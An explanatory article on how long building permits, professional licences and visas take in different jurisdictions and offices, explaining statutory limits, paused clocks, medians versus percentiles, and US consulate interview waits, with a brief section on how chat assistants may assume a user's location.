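# Permit and visa timelines by jurisdiction, and whether AI assistants assume the United States

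## What determines how long a permit or visa takes?

Building permits, professional licences and visas are approvals that a person must have before building, practising a regulated trade or entering a country. An authority grants each one after checking an application, and most applicants want to know beforehand how long the check will take. Some ask a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude a question like "How long does a permit for a house extension take?"

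A New Zealand council has 20 working days to process a building consent application, according to *Understanding the building consent process* from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). In the English borough of Runnymede, the council's *How long does it take?* gives 42 days for prior notification, a procedure available for larger home extensions. Most other applications there take at most 8 weeks. These periods cover different checks, because the New Zealand council compares the plans with the Building Code, while an English planning authority decides how land can be used. The time also varies by type of application within one office. A New Zealand council has only 10 working days when the applicant uses plans that MBIE has already approved.

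The question is therefore *underspecified*, meaning its right answer depends on two facts the user has not given: the type of application and the place. The place matters because it determines the *deciding office*, the authority whose queue and rules set the duration, such as a city building department, a licensing board or a consulate.

### The parts of the wait

The applicant gathers documents and, for some approvals, waits for an appointment. After submission, the office checks that nothing is missing, and the file waits for a reviewer. One or more bodies review it and may send it back for corrections. The office then decides and, if it approves the application, issues the permit or returns the passport with the visa in it. Ashford Borough Council's *Process and Timescales* gives an English example of the steps from submission to decision: receipt, validation, assignment to an officer,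 consultation and publicity, then recommendation and decision.

Offices usually publish only the *processing time*, which runs from a complete application to the decision. It excludes the weeks an applicant spends preparing drawings or bank statements, and the *appointment wait*, which is the time until an applicant can get an interview or a submission slot. The US State Department publishes the appointment wait for visas separately. Columbia ISSO's *U.S. Department of State Visa Wait Times Website* (2025), a notice from Columbia University's office for international students and scholars, describes the method used since April 2025. For each city, the department averages the time from fee payment to interview over the previous month and reports it in 30-day steps. The average doesn't account for applicants whom a consulate excuses from the interview. Because it reflects people who paid some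 time ago, the department also estimates the next available appointment, which is more useful to a new applicant.

An incomplete application can cause delays that official processing times don't include. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) starts counting on the day it receives a complete application and may return an incomplete one, as IRCC's *Check our current processing times* explains. For a postal application, the count starts on the day it reaches the mailroom. In England, the formal 8-week period for deciding a planning application begins only after validation, according to Planning Portal's *How long does it take for a decision after I submit my planning application?*

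The time counted often includes work by outside bodies. Fire and Emergency New Zealand has 10 working days to comment on projects that affect a building's fire safety systems. The council's clock keeps running during that time, and the council may grant the consent if it hears nothing. Visa offices also wait for outside bodies. In *Visa processing times*, the Australian Department of Home Affairs lists information from agencies that deal with health, character and national security as one reason processing times vary.

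Some applicants wait longer than the published processing time. The U.S. Department of State's *Administrative Processing Information* says that its processing times exclude the return of the passport by courier or post. They also exclude administrative processing, the further inquiries that a consular officer may order after the interview. By then the officer has formally refused the visa, but the applicant may still receive it after the inquiries. The department gives no usual duration for these inquiries and says only that it varies by case.

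### Limits, targets and observed times

A *statutory time limit* is the period in which an office must decide by law. The government guidance *Determining a planning application* gives the limits for planning permission in England as 8 weeks for most applications, 13 weeks for major development and 16 weeks for a project that needs an environmental impact assessment. If the authority misses the limit, the applicant may appeal to the Secretary of State. The government also has a looser policy, the "planning guarantee", that an authority should decide within 16 weeks, or 26 for a major application. If the authority has not decided by then and the applicant has not appealed, the applicant gets the fee back, unless they have agreed on a longer period.

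A service target has no such legal force. IRCC's *What is the difference between processing times and service standards?* defines Canada's service standard as a commitment to process an application within a certain time under normal circumstances. IRCC does not update these standards regularly, and some programmes have none. The department aims to meet them for at least 80% of complete applications, but IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a parliamentary committee briefing, acknowledges that the department may fall short when more people apply than there are places. An old standard that is still published online can therefore be much shorter than the current wait.

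For some application types, IRCC reports how long it took to process 80% of past applications, looking back six months for permanent residence and 8 to 16 weeks for temporary residence. For others, it publishes a forecast. IRCC's *How are processing times calculated?* lists the forecast's inputs as the applications already in hand, the number the department expects to process each month, and the admissions the government allows for the year. A forecast is more relevant to applicants because it estimates the wait for someone who applies today. But it rests on more assumptions, and IRCC warns that it does not account for a sharp rise in applications or an urgent shift in priorities.

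### Stopped clocks

New Zealand councils have 20 working days to process a building consent application, but the count can be paused. When essential information is missing, the council requests it and stops work, and the count stops until a complete reply arrives. MBIE's *Building Consent System Statutory Performance Monitoring* (2026) estimates that 61.9% of applications drew such a request in the June quarter of 2026. Councils processed 95.7% of applications within the limit. The median time was 9 working days excluding pauses and 14 from receipt to decision.

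The 9-day figure is hard to use for two reasons. Adding it to the median time for a reply to a request, 8 working days, does not give 14, because MBIE measures replies only where there was a request, and medians of different groups do not add up. The figure also combines building consents, which took a median of 13 days, with the certificates that councils give for finished work, which took a median of 4. For someone planning an extension, the 13-day median is the better starting point.

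Applications with a request took a median of 12 processing days, compared with 5 for the rest, and MBIE concludes that requests more than double the processing time. Requests probably don't cause all of that difference, because complex projects draw more requests and would take longer to review anyway.

Who is to blame for the pauses is disputed. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the building minister, Chris Penk, criticised councils for "stopping the clock" after annual data showed pauses in about 64% of applications. That figure alone does not show who is responsible, because it counts a pause the same way whether the applicant forgot a drawing or the reviewer asked for something unnecessary.

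Another way English authorities can get more time is to agree a later date with the applicant in writing. The government then judges the authority by the share of decisions it made within either the statutory period or the agreed extension, so a decision after 20 weeks can count as on time. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning currently agrees to no extensions, according to its *Planning application decision timescales*. It refuses an application it finds unacceptable, and the applicant has to submit a new one. Every decision may then arrive within 8 weeks even though the homeowner has had to apply twice.

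### Median, mean and 80th percentile

Even an observed processing time depends on which statistic the office chooses. For example, a hypothetical office might decide ten applications after 8, 10, 12, 14, 18, 22, 26, 45, 65 and 130 days.

- The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 20 days, halfway between 18 and 22.
- The mean is 350 ÷ 10 = 35 days.
- The 80th percentile, the time within which the office finished four cases in five, is 45 days.

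All three figures are correct. If the next applicants fare like these ten, half will wait longer than the median and one in five will wait longer than the 80th percentile. The 45 days are the safer guide for deciding when to book a builder or a flight.

The mean depends heavily on the slowest case. If that case had taken 330 days instead of 130, the mean would have risen to 55, while the median and the 80th percentile would not have changed. MBIE reports medians for this reason, and because they make councils of different sizes easier to compare. However, a median shows almost nothing about the slowest cases, and a complicated project may well be one of them.

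Unfinished cases also distort reported processing times. The Australian Department of Home Affairs calculates its processing times only from applications it has granted or refused. Suppose the 130-day case above were still open when the office compiled its figures. The mean of the other nine would be about 24 days, even though no one's wait had been shorter. Once the office decided the old case, the mean would rise to 35. An office that clears its backlog can therefore seem to be getting slower, and the Australian department lists decisions on older applications among the factors that increase its processing times.

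### Which place matters

The name of a country is sometimes enough to find the legal limit. It is rarely enough to find the queue.

| Approval | Where the rules come from | Whose queue the applicant joins | Other facts that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building consent (New Zealand) or planning permission (England) | Country | Council or local planning authority | Type and size of the work |
| Building permit in a federal country such as the United States | Usually state and city or county | City or county building department | Type and size of the work |
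| Professional licence | Country, or state or province in many federations | Licensing board | Where the applicant trained |
| Visitor or student visa | Destination country | Often one consulate in one city | Nationality, country of residence |
| Permanent residence | Destination country | National immigration department | Country of application, places available that year |

Visa timelines depend on more facts than permit timelines do. Nationality often determines whether a traveller needs a visa, and residence usually determines which consulate handles the application. An Indian citizen who lives in Germany and wants to visit the United States can therefore face a different wait from a German neighbour or a cousin in Mumbai.

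Some places have no official figure. IRCC breaks down some of its processing times by the country people apply from, but shows no time for countries with too few applications. The Australian Department of Home Affairs likewise leaves out offices with too few decisions for a reliable calculation.

### Where an assistant's answer can come from

A chat assistant's answer can come from the statistical patterns that its language model learned from a very large body of text. If that text contains many pages about permits in one country, the model may give that country's durations to a user who named none. The *assumed jurisdiction* is the country or region whose rules the assistant applies in such a case. Learned durations also become outdated, whereas Canada's immigration department (IRCC) updates its historical processing times every week. The answer can also draw on the conversation. A user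 may have mentioned Auckland three messages earlier, or may write "building consent" where an American would write "building permit". The conversation also includes the *system prompt*, the instructions that the company or developer gives the model before the user's first message, which may name a country.

An assistant can also get information from outside the conversation. Some assistants store notes from earlier chats, some receive an approximate location from the user's device, and some can search the web. Fetching documents or past conversations for the model to answer from is called *retrieval*. Each of these sources can supply the wrong fact. A stored note may predate a move. A device's location does not reveal its owner's nationality, and the house in question may be in another city. A web search can find the deciding office's current figures, but only if the search terms point to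 the right office, which requires knowing the place. If no source supplies the place, the assistant can ask a *clarifying question* before answering, such as where the house is.

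## How much do building permit and licence times differ from place to place?

A company building a warehouse could expect to spend 89 days on permits and related procedures in New York, 183 in Paris and 400 in São Paulo. econlife (2017), an economics blog, quoted these figures from *Doing Business*, a World Bank comparison of business regulation around the world. The number of procedures doesn't explain the difference, since Paris took about twice as long as New York but required only 9 procedures, compared with New York's 15.

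The World Bank last collected permit data for *Doing Business* in May 2019 and ended the project in 2021, so its figures are no longer current.

### One warehouse in one city

The World Bank's *Dealing with Construction Permits methodology* explains how the figures were collected. The bank sent a questionnaire to people who work with permits, such as architects, construction lawyers, builders and officials. It recorded every procedure required to build the same hypothetical warehouse in each place, with the time and cost of each procedure.

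The total includes notifications, inspections and utility connections as well as the wait for a permit, according to the World Bank's archived data page, *Dealing with construction permits*. New York's 89 days therefore don't measure how long the city's building department takes to review plans.

The World Bank also invented the builder, BuildCo, and assumed that it was fully licensed, domestically owned and based in the economy's largest business city. An earlier chapter, also titled *Dealing with construction permits*, placed the warehouse on that city's outskirts, outside any special economic zone. Fixing these details let the bank compare 183 economies on one case. But it also means that a figure quoted for France is a figure for Paris and does not show how long a permit takes in Toulouse.

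A reform in one city could change a whole country's figure. The Philippine figure was based on a warehouse in Quezon City, where the local government let the fire service take applications inside the building official's office. *Dealing with Construction Permits*, a Philippine summary of the reform, reports a drop from 24 steps and 94 days to 16 steps and 61 days. The reform would not have helped a builder in another Philippine city. Reforms can also make a figure obsolete quickly. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2014* credits a set of changes in Ukraine with cutting 161 days.

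Firms' own reports can differ widely from these estimates. *Doing Business* gave about 180 days for a construction permit in India in 2014. In the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, Indian firms that had obtained a permit reported an average of 33 days, with answers ranging from 1 day to 365. Part of the gap is probably because the surveys ask about any construction-related permit, while *Doing Business* estimated the time for an entire warehouse. The surveys also leave out firms that never applied, and the World Bank notes that builders tend to go ahead without a permit where the procedures are too complicated or costly. Even so, the answers varied so much that no particular firm could have safely planned on either 33 or 180 days.

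Long waits occur in rich countries as well. In the World Bank's 2024 survey of the United States (World Bank, 2025), the longest wait was 730 days. Its 2024 survey of Czechia has the same maximum, so firms may have rounded to two years, or the survey may cap the answer.

### Scores instead of days

*Doing Business* ended after an independent investigation found that senior World Bank officials had pressed staff to alter data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to *Ease of doing business* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint, the clearest effect was to raise China's ranking.

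Its successor is Business Ready, or B-READY. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies with data as of 1 September 2024, and draws on almost 5,000 local experts and 58,000 surveyed firms. The bank planned to publish data for all 164 economies by the end of 2026.

B-READY's headline results are scores from 0 to 100. Building permits fall under a topic called business location, along with property registration and environmental requirements. Italy leads that topic with 83.6 points, ahead of Singapore with 80.8 and South Korea with 79.9, according to the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data*. Italy's lead doesn't mean it issues permits fastest, because the topic score combines three scores, and only operational efficiency reflects actual time and cost. That was Italy's lowest of the three, at a little over 70, while its regulations scored 93.0.

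The average economy scored 68 for both regulations and efficiency but only 43 for public services, a category that covers whether offices publish their fees and timelines. In many countries, an applicant may find no official estimate of how long a permit takes.

### Gaps within one country

The OECD's *Boosting business in regions by improving the business environment* compared regions in 31 countries. A construction permit took 110 days longer in a country's slowest region than in its fastest. That gap is larger than the 94-day difference between New York and Paris in the *Doing Business* figures, although the two comparisons use different data.

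The World Bank has also applied the *Doing Business* method to several cities within the same country. The World Bank's *From local practice to national reform* (2025) used such data from 2017 to 2022 to study members of the European Union. The time to transfer a property varied more within Greece than between the 16 countries compared. This is only indirect evidence about building permits, since property transfer is a different procedure. Still, all Greek cities have the same national legislature, so the most likely causes of such a gap are local practice and local queues.

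In the United States, cities and counties issue most building permits. The Common Sense Institute Arizona, a think tank, examined nearly 3 million permits from the state's 106 permitting jurisdictions, most of them for repairs and replacements. According to Construction Owners' *Arizona permits add 23 days*, the fastest quarter of jurisdictions approved a permit in five days, while the slowest took more than 16. The institute also found that each extra day of waiting for a permit was associated with four extra days on the whole project. The wait may not cause the longer projects, because complicated jobs take longer both to approve and to build.

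Texas shows a wider range. San Antonio averaged 2.3 days in its 2024 financial year against a goal of 3, according to BiggerPockets' *Ranking Texas cities by permit processing time*, a post on a forum for property investors. Georgetown and Round Rock, neighbouring cities outside Austin, took 18 and 30 days. The post is a weak source, since only 45 of its 75 cities had official or city-stated figures, but it shows how quickly such figures go out of date. Dallas reported a median of 68 days for residential permits in 2022 and 8 days in 2024.

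Some offices publish a target and how often they meet it. The City of St. Louis' *Building Division Data* gives a goal of issuing 80% of building permits within 30 days, which the division had missed for three quarters in a row. Applications had risen by 25% after a recent move online, which may have contributed to the delays. Other places report their backlog instead. According to a report by the State of Hawaii, Honolulu received around 19,700 building permit applications in 2023, issued about 14,800 permits and carried nearly 5,000 applications over to the next year. These figures show that the queue was growing, but not how long applicants waited.

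### Four figures for San Francisco

A housing project in San Francisco needs planning approval, called entitlement in California, and then a building permit. In late 2022, The Real Deal's *Wait times for building permits in SF stretches into years* (2022) cited state data showing that entitlement took an average of 450 days. The city reported to California's housing department that building permits took another 605 days on average in 2022, compared with 418 in the state's second-slowest jurisdiction. A project that matched both San Francisco averages would have waited almost three years before construction could start.

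The 605-day figure appears as background in the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Post-Entitlement Permitting in San Francisco* (2026), a study for the city's Board of Supervisors. The study itself gives three newer medians:

- 280 days for housing permits that the city issued between January 2024 and 12 August 2025, whenever the developer had applied.
- 114 days for housing permits that the developer applied for, and the city issued, within that same period.
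- 177 days for every permit that went through full review, housing or not, and that the city issued between December 2024 and November 2025.

The 280-day figure overstates how long the building permit alone takes. Before 2024, developers usually applied for entitlement and the building permit together, so many older cases include time spent on planning approval.

The 114-day figure has the opposite fault, because it counts only permits the city had issued by 12 August 2025. An application filed on 1 January 2024 could take up to 589 days and still be in the data, but one filed on 1 June 2025 had to be granted within 72 days. Slow cases from recent months are therefore missing, and the median is too low. The median wait for a developer who applies today is probably longer than 114 days.

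Using the 280-day figure, the analyst concludes that San Francisco takes longer than every city it compared except Denver, where the average is 274 days. Seattle's median for housing permits is 185 days, San Diego's is 134 and Austin's is 91. With the 114-day figure, San Francisco would be faster than Seattle and San Diego, though neither figure gives a fair comparison. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the 280 days as an average time to approve permits, but it is a median and includes planning time for many cases.

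The medians exclude applications that are still open. The city had 1,389 such applications for housing, some from as early as 2017, and half of them had been open for more than 1,491 days, or about four years. Many are probably for abandoned projects. Since December 2025, a city ordinance has made applications expire after 730 days unless the applicant gets an extension.

### Short reviews, long waits

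The type of permit can matter more than the city. San Francisco approves small jobs, such as new windows or minor remodels, "over the counter", typically in one day. The San Francisco Building Inspection Commission's *PermitSF Shot Clocks* (2026) lists a 2026 target of keeping that median at one calendar day. In Austin, the BiggerPockets post gives 5 business days for an interior remodel and 15 for an addition. The city's housing permits take a median of 91 days, as noted above, and larger projects also need a site plan, which takes an average of 465 days. Approval in Austin can therefore take from one week to more than a year, depending on the project.

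For larger projects, the reported times cover several rounds of review. State law gives a Californian city 15 business days to check whether a housing application is complete, then 30 business days for each round of review, or 60 if the project has more than 25 homes. The median housing application in San Francisco goes through three rounds. At that number, the city can take 15 + 3 × 30 = 105 business days, or almost five months, on a project of 25 homes or fewer without missing a deadline, not counting the time the developer needs to correct the plans.

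City statistics can understate how long permit review takes. San Francisco's median first review takes about 15 days, but the city calculates that median across all the desks that examine the plans, such as fire, structural and planning. In one analyst's example, five of six desks finish in 14 days and the sixth takes 40, so the median is 14 days but the developer waits 40.

It is unclear who causes the rest of the delay. In the 114-day group, no single department had a median of more than 30 days, and departments usually work in parallel, so the analyst infers that applicants may hold their files for long periods. That is plausible, but departments don't always work in parallel. One application from March 2022 didn't reach the city's forestry bureau until January 2023, and the bureau didn't begin its review until July 2024. San Francisco's software doesn't separate the city's time from the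 applicant's, whereas Seattle and Austin track both.

### What an English "permit" is

An American who asks about a building permit in England may be asking about two approvals. Planning permission settles whether the owner may use the land as proposed. Building regulations approval covers whether the construction is safe and meets technical standards, which is closer to what an American building department checks. Some projects need both, and others need only building regulations approval. A figure for "the permit" in England is useful only if it is clear which approval it measures.

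The official statistics on planning leave building regulations out. For planning permission, they report the share of decisions made on time, with and without agreed extensions. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Planning applications in England* (2026) gives these shares for January to March 2026:

| Type of application | On time, counting agreed extensions | Within the statutory limit | Decisions with an agreement |
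|---|---|---|---|
| Major (13 weeks) | 91% | 19% | 77% |
| Minor (8 weeks) | 87% | 38% | 54% |
| Other, including home extensions (8 weeks) | 90% | 56% | 37% |

Authorities decided between 19% and 91% of major applications within 13 weeks, and the published percentages don't narrow that range further. Of the 23% of major decisions without an agreement, authorities made 81% within the limit, which is about 19% of all major decisions. The column for the statutory limit therefore seems to leave out every application with an agreement, even one that the authority decided in week 10. The remaining 81% of major decisions didn't necessarily take longer than 13 weeks.

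Leaving aside outliers, the share of minor applications decided within the statutory limit varied between authorities from 0% to 89%, and the share for the "other" category from 11% to 96%. Depending on the district, a homeowner can almost count on a decision within 8 weeks or should expect the authority to ask for more time.

Dividing the number of open applications by the number received each week gives a very rough average duration. Authorities had about 111,000 applications open at any time during the quarter and received about 6,100 a week over the year. If the queue is stable, an application stays open for 111,000 ÷ 6,100, or about 18 weeks, on average. This average mixes home extensions with housing estates and includes applications that have been dormant for years, as in San Francisco, so most homeowners will wait less. But it suggests that 8 weeks is not a typical wait across all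 applications.

### Licences

Licence times are even harder to compare than permit times. B-READY's ten topics follow the life of a firm, and none covers personal licences such as a nurse's. The closest measure is company registration. In the Philippines, registering a domestic firm took about 75 days in the 2024 edition and 53 in the 2025 edition, according to the Philippine news site Dito Sa Pilipinas, which cited the government's anti-red-tape agency. For a foreign-owned firm, the time fell from about 106 days to 77.5. The World Bank warns that changes in method can also cause differences between the two editions, so some of the improvement may not be real.

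The United Kingdom has one national register of nurses, while in the United States each state has its own board of nursing. A single US figure for licensing time would therefore have to average over dozens of boards, unlike a UK figure. Many US states also belong to a compact that recognises one licence in all of them, so a nurse who holds such a licence may not have to wait at all to work in another member state. In both countries, the time also depends on where the nurse trained, because a foreign qualification needs extra checks.

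Business licences raise the same difficulty as permits, since opening one business can require several approvals. Jollibee, a fast-food chain, opened a restaurant on San Francisco's Market Street in July 2026, nearly six years after its first permit application. According to GrowSF's *Only 405 Homes Built in First Half of 2026* (2026), a local advocacy group's newsletter, it needed historic-preservation approval for small exterior changes and permission for an underground utility line. It also had to coordinate crane work with the regional railway and comply with noise rules for rooftop equipment. The case is extreme, and the six years include any delays the company itself caused. A café in an existing restaurant space would need far fewer approvals.

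### When silence counts as consent

In 2020, San Francisco voters passed Proposition H, under which qualifying shops and restaurants should get a permit decision within 30 days. GrowSF points out that the law only requires departments to try to meet that deadline. If they miss it, the owner still can't open until the permit is approved.

Some laws provide for *tacit approval*, which means an application counts as approved if the office hasn't answered by the statutory deadline. For a complete application, the deadline is then the longest the applicant can have to wait. Under England's procedure for larger home extensions, for example, the homeowner may build if the council hasn't decided within 42 days, as long as the extension follows the general rules for its type.

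If a local planning authority in England doesn't decide an ordinary planning application on time, the applicant gains only the right to appeal. The Planning Inspectorate decides most appeals. Its chief operating officer, Warth (2026), reports in *The planning marathon making improvements in the long run* that it took a median of 19.1 weeks from validation to decision over the previous 12 months.

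In California, a city's silence counts in the applicant's favour at only one step. If the city doesn't respond to a housing permit application within 15 business days, the application counts as complete. This starts the review but doesn't give the applicant the right to build.

Even where tacit approval applies, an office that is running out of time can refuse the application or, if the law allows, stop the clock by asking for another document. The weaker the limits on such requests, the further the wait can run past the stated maximum.

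### The figures side by side

| Place | Approval | Measure used | Time | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All procedures for a standard warehouse | *Doing Business* estimate | 89 days | Published by 2017 |
| Paris | Same | Same | 183 days | Published by 2017 |
| São Paulo | Same | Same | 400 days | Published by 2017 |
| Quezon City | Same | Same, after reform | 61 days | Undated |
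| San Francisco | Housing permit, some with planning time | Median, application to issue | 280 days | Jan 2024–Aug 2025 |
| San Francisco | Housing permit, recent applications only | Median, application to issue | 114 days | Jan 2024–Aug 2025 |
| San Francisco | Small jobs over the counter | Typical time | 1 day | 2026 |
| Seattle | Housing permit | Median to issue | 185 days | Jan 2024–Oct 2025 |
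| San Diego | Housing permit | Median to issue | 134 days | 2025 |
| Denver | Housing permit | Average to issue | 274 days | Dec 2024–Dec 2025 |
| Austin | Housing permit | Median to issue | 91 days | Jan 2024–Aug 2025 |
| Austin | Site plan for larger projects | Average | 465 days | Oct 2024–Sept 2025 |
| San Antonio | Building permit | Average, from a forum post | 2.3 days | Financial year 2024 |
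| England | Planning permission, minor | Share decided within 8 weeks, no extension | 38% | Jan–Mar 2026 |
| England | Planning appeal | Median, validation to decision | 19.1 weeks | Year to June 2026 |
| New Zealand | Building consent | Median working days, without pauses | 13 days | Apr–June 2026 |
| Philippines | Registration of a domestic firm | B-READY average | 53 days | 2025 edition |

The four warehouse figures include inspections and utility connections, so they can be compared with one another, allowing for their age, but not with any other row. The housing permit figures for Seattle, San Diego and Austin are the most comparable in the table. Denver's figure is an average rather than a median, and of the two San Francisco medians, one is too high and the other too low. San Antonio's 2.3 days is best compared with San Francisco's one day for small jobs, since no city reviews a new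 apartment block in two days.

England's 38% is a share of decisions and can't be converted to days. New Zealand's 13 days are working days and exclude pauses, whereas the US housing figures are calendar days and include the time applicants spend on corrections. The Philippine row covers company registration rather than construction, so it can't be compared with any other row.

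## How much do visa times differ by consulate, country and applicant?

In September 2026, the next available interview for a US visitor visa was within two weeks in Perth and 21 months away in Sydney. Both figures appear in Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), a chart based on the US State Department's update of 17 September. The department measures waits the same way at all its embassies and consulates, so they are easier to compare than the permit times of different cities.

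### The wait for a US visitor visa

The U.S. State Department publishes two waits for each embassy and consulate: the average for the previous month and the current wait for the next available appointment. Both are given in 30-day months and 15-day half months, including weekends and holidays, according to a University of Pennsylvania notice, *U.S. State Department Updates Global Visa Wait Times Website* (Penn Global, 2025). The waits below are in months and come from the 17 August 2026 update, as listed by the immigration law firm BAL (2026).

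| Post | Visitor visa, next available | Visitor visa, average | Student or exchange visa, next available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Under 0.5 | No figure | Under 0.5 |
| Guangzhou | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mexico City | 4 | 6.5 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 9 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Bogotá | 9 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Mumbai | 14 | 14 | 2 |

Wait times can depend more on the type of visa than on the city. In Mumbai, a tourist faced a wait of 14 months and a student 2 months. By late November, students in New Delhi could get an interview in less than half a month, according to Business Today's *US student visa wait times see sharp decline in Delhi, Mumbai, Chennai*, while tourists there still faced a wait of nine months. In Guangzhou, however, students waited longer than tourists.

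The two measures can also rank cities differently. Hindustan Times' *US visa appointments* (2026) reported that Hyderabad had India's longest visitor visa wait in the 24 November update, at 10.5 months. NDTV Profit's *US Visa Wait Times* (2026) used the same update and named Mumbai, at 9.5 months. Both were right, because the first ranked cities by next available appointment and the second by average wait.

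Hindustan Times' *US visa wait times for Indians rise* reported that in October the average wait in New Delhi was seven months, but the next available appointment was 11 months away. The next appointment is the better guide for a new applicant, but it can be too pessimistic because embassies and consulates regularly release extra slots and applicants can move to an earlier one.

Some of the longest queues are in countries whose citizens rarely need the visa. In September, the wait was 20 months in Toronto and 18 in Vancouver, and Business Today's *US visitor visa delays* (2026) counted six Canadian cities with waits of 14 months or more. Canadians don't need a visa for an ordinary visit to the United States, and most Australians can travel with an online authorisation, so the applicants in Toronto and Sydney are mostly citizens of other countries who live there. An Indian citizen living in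 Toronto may wait longer for an interview than one living in Mumbai.

### Why the queues differ

The average wait for a US visitor visa interview rose from 26 days in the 2019 financial year to 201 days in 2025, according to *Nonimmigrant Visas* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A follow-up GAO post, *Long Visa Wait Times May Be Affecting Lucrative U.S. Tourism Industry* (2026), identifies the in-person interview as the step that causes the long waits. An office can send a file to colleagues elsewhere, but an interview requires an available officer and window in the right city.

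The number of officers working on temporary visas fell from 1,342 in 2024 to 904 in 2025, while applications rose from 13.29 million to 13.54 million. Applications per officer therefore rose from about 9,900 to about 15,000.

Officers are also spread unevenly. India had 21,401 applications per officer in 2025, compared with 10,135 in China and 13,118 in Brazil. NDTV's *346 Days And Counting*, which reported on the same audit, gives average waits of 346 days in India, 34 in China and 32 in Brazil. India thus had about twice China's workload per officer but ten times its wait. Such a gap is possible because a queue keeps growing for as long as more people join it than officers can interview, so even a modest shortage of officers can produce a very long wait if it lasts for years.

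Staffing doesn't fully explain the differences in wait times. Brazil had more applications per officer than China but a slightly shorter wait. The auditors found too few interview windows in New Delhi, and a planned move to a new building there won't add any. State Department officials also told them that some paid agents reserve interview slots and sell them to clients. The department has changed its scheduling system to prevent this.

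### Rules that change an applicant's wait

Many people used to have 48 months to renew a US visa without an interview. In February 2025, the State Department cut that period to 12 months, according to Mwakilishi's *US Visa Delays Stretch Into 2027 as New Immigration Rules Take Effect* (2026), an article on a Kenyan diaspora news site. Many long-term visa holders, including skilled workers on H-1B visas, then had to attend interviews again.

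Since 1 October 2025, most other applicants have needed an interview too. The State Department's *Interview Waiver Update September 18, 2025* (2025) extends the requirement to children under 14 and people over 79. The main exceptions are diplomats, officials, and people who renew a visitor visa within 12 months. An 80-year-old in Hyderabad applying for the first time must therefore wait more than ten months for an interview.

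The rule also lengthens the queue for everyone else, because more people compete for the same interviews. AILA, an association of US immigration lawyers that opposes the rule, reports in *A Better Way on Immigration* that the average visitor visa wait rose by 95% after the changes. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the rule, because the loss of a third of the officers would have lengthened waits anyway.

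The State Department has also made it harder to avoid a long wait by applying abroad. In an earlier notice, *Worldwide Visa Operations*, it encouraged applicants to use posts with shorter waits, even outside their own country. In September 2025, it instructed them to book in the country where they live or hold citizenship. For countries without routine visa services, it named other posts, such as Warsaw and Astana for Russians. Applicants usually can't transfer the fee to another country, and some may not see a post's calendar until they have paid, according to BAL's update of March 2026. Someone in Mumbai who tries Seoul therefore risks losing the fee. Applying in another city in the same country is easier, and a Sydney resident may save more than a year by flying to Perth.

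Citizens of some countries cannot get certain visas however long they wait. Restrictions from 2025 still fully or partly limit visas for citizens of numerous countries, according to the law firm Mintz's *2026 Holiday Travel Advisory For Foreign Nationals* (2026). BAL put the wait in Abuja, Nigeria's capital, at under half a month in July 2026. The restrictions cover visitor visas for Nigerians, which may explain the short wait. In August, the department gave no figure for Abuja. A missing figure shouldn't be read as "no wait", because it can mean that a post has paused or suspended a service.

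Visitor visa applicants at a few posts can also pay for an earlier interview. A trial that began in July 2026 offers this option in Mexico, and later in Canada and four Latin American capitals. It costs $750 on top of the usual $185 fee, according to Legit.ng's *US to End Expedited Visa Appointment Program in December 31 2026*. Two applicants in Toronto with the same nationality and travel plans can therefore have very different waits.

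### What the published wait leaves out

An applicant who gets an early interview may still wait for the visa. The State Department's wait times only cover the period up to the interview, so they leave out the time taken by the decision, the return of the passport and any further checks (administrative processing). According to Mintz, these checks delay a visa by several weeks to several months.

The checks also depend on the applicant. The department now reviews the social media activity of applicants for many student and work visas, and may tell them to make their profiles public. Mintz expects this to lead to more questions and slower decisions. A student in New Delhi who waits half a month for an interview may therefore still be unable to fly within three weeks.

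### Other visa systems

The American figures omit the time a consulate takes to decide on an application, for which European consulates have a legal deadline. Under the Visa Code of the Schengen area, a group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders, a consulate has 15 calendar days to decide on an admissible application. It can extend this to 45 days if the case needs closer examination.

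The 15 days don't include the wait for an appointment at the consulate or at the contractor that collects its applications. Under the Code, applicants should, as a rule, get an appointment within two weeks, but the EU publishes no city-by-city table like the American one to show how often they do. If the first free appointment is six weeks away, an applicant can expect to wait 42 + 15 = 57 days, or 87 if the consulate uses the full extension.

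The applicant's itinerary determines which consulate decides the application. A traveller normally applies to the country where they will spend the most time, so swapping two nights in Rome for two in Paris can move the application from the Italian consulate to the French one. The legal deadline stays the same, but the wait for an appointment may be very different.

UK Visas and Immigration aims to decide visitor visa applications from abroad within three weeks, normally counted from when the applicant gives fingerprints and a photograph at a visa application centre. This standard is the same worldwide, so it doesn't show how actual waits differ between cities such as Lagos and Lima. Where a priority service is available, applicants can pay for a faster decision.

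Canada breaks down its visitor visa times by country of application, so applicants in Nairobi and Manila can see different figures, but those in Mumbai and Chennai see the same one. The lack of city-level figures matters less than it would in the American system, because most applicants for a Canadian visitor visa don't need an interview and officers elsewhere can work on their files.

People already in the United States often apply to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) instead of a consulate, for example to become citizens or to change from visitor to student status. For many forms, USCIS publishes the time within which it completed 80% of recent cases, by category and office. If a local office handles the form, the wait can depend on where the applicant lives.

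USCIS also publishes national median processing times. *Legal Immigration in Numbers* (Esterline, 2026), a report for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, uses them to track the agency. A median is shorter than the 80% figure for the same cases, so someone who finds both online may wrongly conclude that the process has become faster.

| System | Main published figure | When the count starts | What it varies by |
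|---|---|---|---|
| US visitor visa | Wait for an interview | Payment of the fee, for the average | Post |
| Schengen visa | Legal limit of 15 days, or up to 45 | Admissible application | Same limit at all consulates |
| UK visitor visa | Target of three weeks | Usually fingerprints and photograph | Same target worldwide |
| Canadian visitor visa | Recent processing time | Complete application | Country of application |
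| USCIS | Time for 80% of completed cases | Receipt of the application | Form, category and often office |

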